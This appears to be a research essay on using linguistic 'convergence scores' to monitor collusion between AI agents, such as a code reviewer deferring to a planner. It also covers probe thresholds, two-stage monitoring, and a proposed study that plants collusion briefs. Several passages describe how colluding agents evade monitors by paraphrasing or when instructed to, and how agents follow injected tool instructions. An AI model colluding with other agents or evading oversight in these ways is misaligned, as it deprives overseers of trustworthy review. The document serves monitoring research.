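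A monitor can rank cases well and still miss every one it should detect at its chosen threshold. Gao tested whether a probe could predict if an agent would carry out malicious instructions it had just read, which were planted in a tool's output. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent followed the instructions. The test had slightly fewer such cases than the 40 Gao had set as the minimum for a firm conclusion.

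### Tracking one pair over time

Convergence scores are most promising for tracking the same two agents over months. Each month, the company could pool all the exchanges between its reviewer and one coding agent and compare the score with those from earlier months. The only baseline it would need is the pair's own history, and pooling would reduce the sampling error that makes a single conversation's score hard to interpret.

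The monitor would still need a lot of text. If it averaged the coordination score over eight markers whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 670 exchanges a month to detect a change of 0.03, which is roughly the gap between ChatGPT's function-word score and its users'.

The models, instructions and mix of tasks would also have to stay the same, and the reviewer would need some memory of earlier work for past exchanges to affect its new reviews. The company should also score the reviewer's exchanges with other coding agents. If the score rose with all of them, the reviewer or the work had probably changed. If it rose with only one agent, the company would have a reason to test for capture.

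### Showing which agent moved

A directional score could show whether the reviewer adopted the planner's style or the reverse. To measure this, the company would need self-play conversations for each model on the same kind of task, or the same reviewer's conversations with different planners. It would also need repeated runs to rule out chance.

The company could use the direction of convergence to choose a reviewer. It might pair several candidate models with the same planner and look for one that keeps its own style. But a model's style can shift without its position changing, as Grok's did, and a model that keeps its style may still defer to the planner. The company would therefore also have to check which faulty plans each candidate approved, and the style scores would then add little.

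### Tracing a phrase

Tracing a phrase can work within a single conversation, because a long, unusual phrase is unlikely to appear twice by coincidence. If "deferred coverage" appeared first in the coding agent's message, then in the reviewer's memory file, and a week later in a review of someone else's work, the company would have good evidence of how the phrase reached that review.

Tracing a phrase to its source requires a complete, dated record of what each agent read, including instructions, private messages, shared documents and saved notes. The company should also check how often fresh copies of the reviewer produce the phrase unprompted. Even a perfect trace would show only where the words came from.

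*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how agents came to coordinate on a third-party wiki without anyone intending it, and the data are public. As a test, researchers could trace distinctive phrases through the data and check whether this recovers the same sequence of events.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

The company could also use the score to decide which conversations a better monitor should read. With the looser threshold, it would send 5,055 conversations to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would cut the bill from $4,800 to about $240. The selected conversations would be about 12 times as likely to be collusive as randomly chosen ones, but the company would miss the 40 collusive conversations below the threshold. If it used Luna instead of Astra, selecting conversations this way would save only $57 and still miss those 40.

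Two-stage monitoring works well when the first stage is already good. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and passed uncertain cases to a language model. The probe's own accuracy was already close to the language model's, and together they did better than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

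A weak first stage can miss too many cases. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports this problem in a different task, where the goal was to find web pages with overlays such as pop-ups. To keep 95% of the pages with overlays, the first stage had to send 88.6% of all pages to the next stage. When it sent only 36.4%, it missed about 40% of the pages with overlays.

The first stage could use simple fixed rules instead of a convergence score. In *StepShield* (2026), such rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps, so a model had to judge only the rest. The company could write rules for facts it already cares about, such as whether a reviewer approved a plan with no backup test.

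OpenAI also uses indirect signs to find problems, but it has reasoning models interpret them. The models look for subtle reactions that suggest an assistant has failed a user, even if the user hasn't noticed. A convergence score would take less compute but would not measure the meaning of what an agent wrote.

Whichever first stage the company uses, it should also read some of the conversations that stage rejects. But this would not tell it much about missed collusion, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.4 collusive conversations on average. To estimate recall, the company would need to plant test cases.

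### Raising an alarm alone

Using the score alone as an alarm is the least promising option. The false-alarm rate would have to stay well below 1% on new models and tasks, and the score would have to distinguish colluders from honest agents that work closely together. Nobody appears to have shown that a convergence score can meet these requirements.

### Style changes and training pressure

A score can change even when influence hasn't changed. If the company tells its reviewer to quote each line it comments on, phrase overlap will rise sharply at once. If it asks for short bullet points, the function-word score may fall. A model update can have similar effects, and an update to the embedding model can change the scores even if the agents write as before.

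Small changes to a probe's inputs can make it less reliable. Mohsin and Rahman found that new wordings of the agents' instructions pushed false alarms above the intended rate. They fixed this by using wordings that the probe had not seen in training to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones.

The company could limit the problem by keeping the same version of each model for as long as possible. Before each change, it could have the old and new reviewers answer the same saved messages from the planner. Any consistent difference in their scores would come from the new model or instructions, and the company could reset its threshold.

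Training agents against the score would be harder to correct for. If a developer rewarded reviewers for low convergence, the reviewers could learn to replace "rollback path" with "undo route" and still approve every plan. The score would fall, but the reviewers would be no more independent. The same could happen without training if the company kept replacing high-scoring reviewers, because doing so would gradually select for agents that paraphrase.

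OpenAI has a similar concern about the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded this reasoning while training several released models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it expects that enough training pressure would do so.

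Agents may also try to evade a monitor because their instructions tell them to. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all agents about a probe, its recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told colluders to evade it, recall fell to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Evading a phrase-overlap score would probably be easier, since an agent could use different words.

### A study that could validate the score

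To test whether a convergence score is useful, researchers would need conversations in which they know what happened. The migration example could provide four kinds of these conversations.

| Kind of conversation | How researchers could create it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The planner gives a sound reason that the reviewer had not considered | The reviewer's separately recorded opinion changes, but not when the reason is missing |
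| Deference | The planner has a senior title and a weak argument | The reviewer approves the plan but still rates it as unsafe in a separate call, and rejects it when the title is missing |
| Collusion | Both agents receive a secret brief to approve a faulty plan | The agents agree to the scheme in private and act on it |
| Honest teamwork | The agents privately discuss a real fault | They report the fault and decide on the evidence |

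The last column matters because an agent may not do what the researchers intended. *Colosseum* (2026) similarly distinguishes how strongly an agent is instructed to collude from how much it colludes. The study should include agents that refuse instructions to collude. It should also include some unprompted collusion, because Rose and colleagues' probes were much less reliable on it.

Researchers would then replay the conversations with the planner's arguments kept the same but written in a different style, and again with weaker arguments in the original style. They would also replay the conversations unchanged to measure random variation. If the reviewer's wording followed the planner's style but its approvals depended on the arguments, the score would mainly measure copying. If, among replays with the same planner style, the reviewer copied more when it yielded to the planner, the score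 might contain evidence of influence.

Like other monitors, the score should use only messages sent before the decision. Short reviews may then contain too little text to score, which would be a reason not to use the method on them.

Next, researchers should set the threshold on one group of models and apply it unchanged to models, tasks and instructions not used to set it. They should report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and give separate results for honest teamwork, because a score that does well overall could still flag most agents that work together honestly.

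The most important test is whether the convergence score adds anything to a direct check of agents' positions and actions. Researchers could build one monitor that uses what each agent argued in every round, the opinion it gave in a separate call, what it approved, and the length of its messages. A second monitor would use the same information plus the convergence score. To predict a decision, both monitors would have to exclude that decision and anything after it. The score would justify the extra work only if the second monitor caught more cases on new models at the same false-alarm rate.

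Researchers should also test a model that reads the whole transcript. A score calculated from a transcript can't contain information that the transcript lacks. Gao makes the same point about activations and the text that produced them. The score can still help if the model misses a pattern or costs too much to run on every transcript. For a fair comparison, researchers should give the model the same baseline conversations that they used to interpret the score.

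The study would need to be large. Even with 400 collusive conversations, an estimated recall of 40% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a small improvement could easily be due to chance. Researchers should decide in advance how much improvement would justify the cost of the baselines. If the convergence score improved recall by less than that, the company could instead spend the money on recording its reviewers' opinions separately and planting faults in plans to see which faults the reviewers catch.
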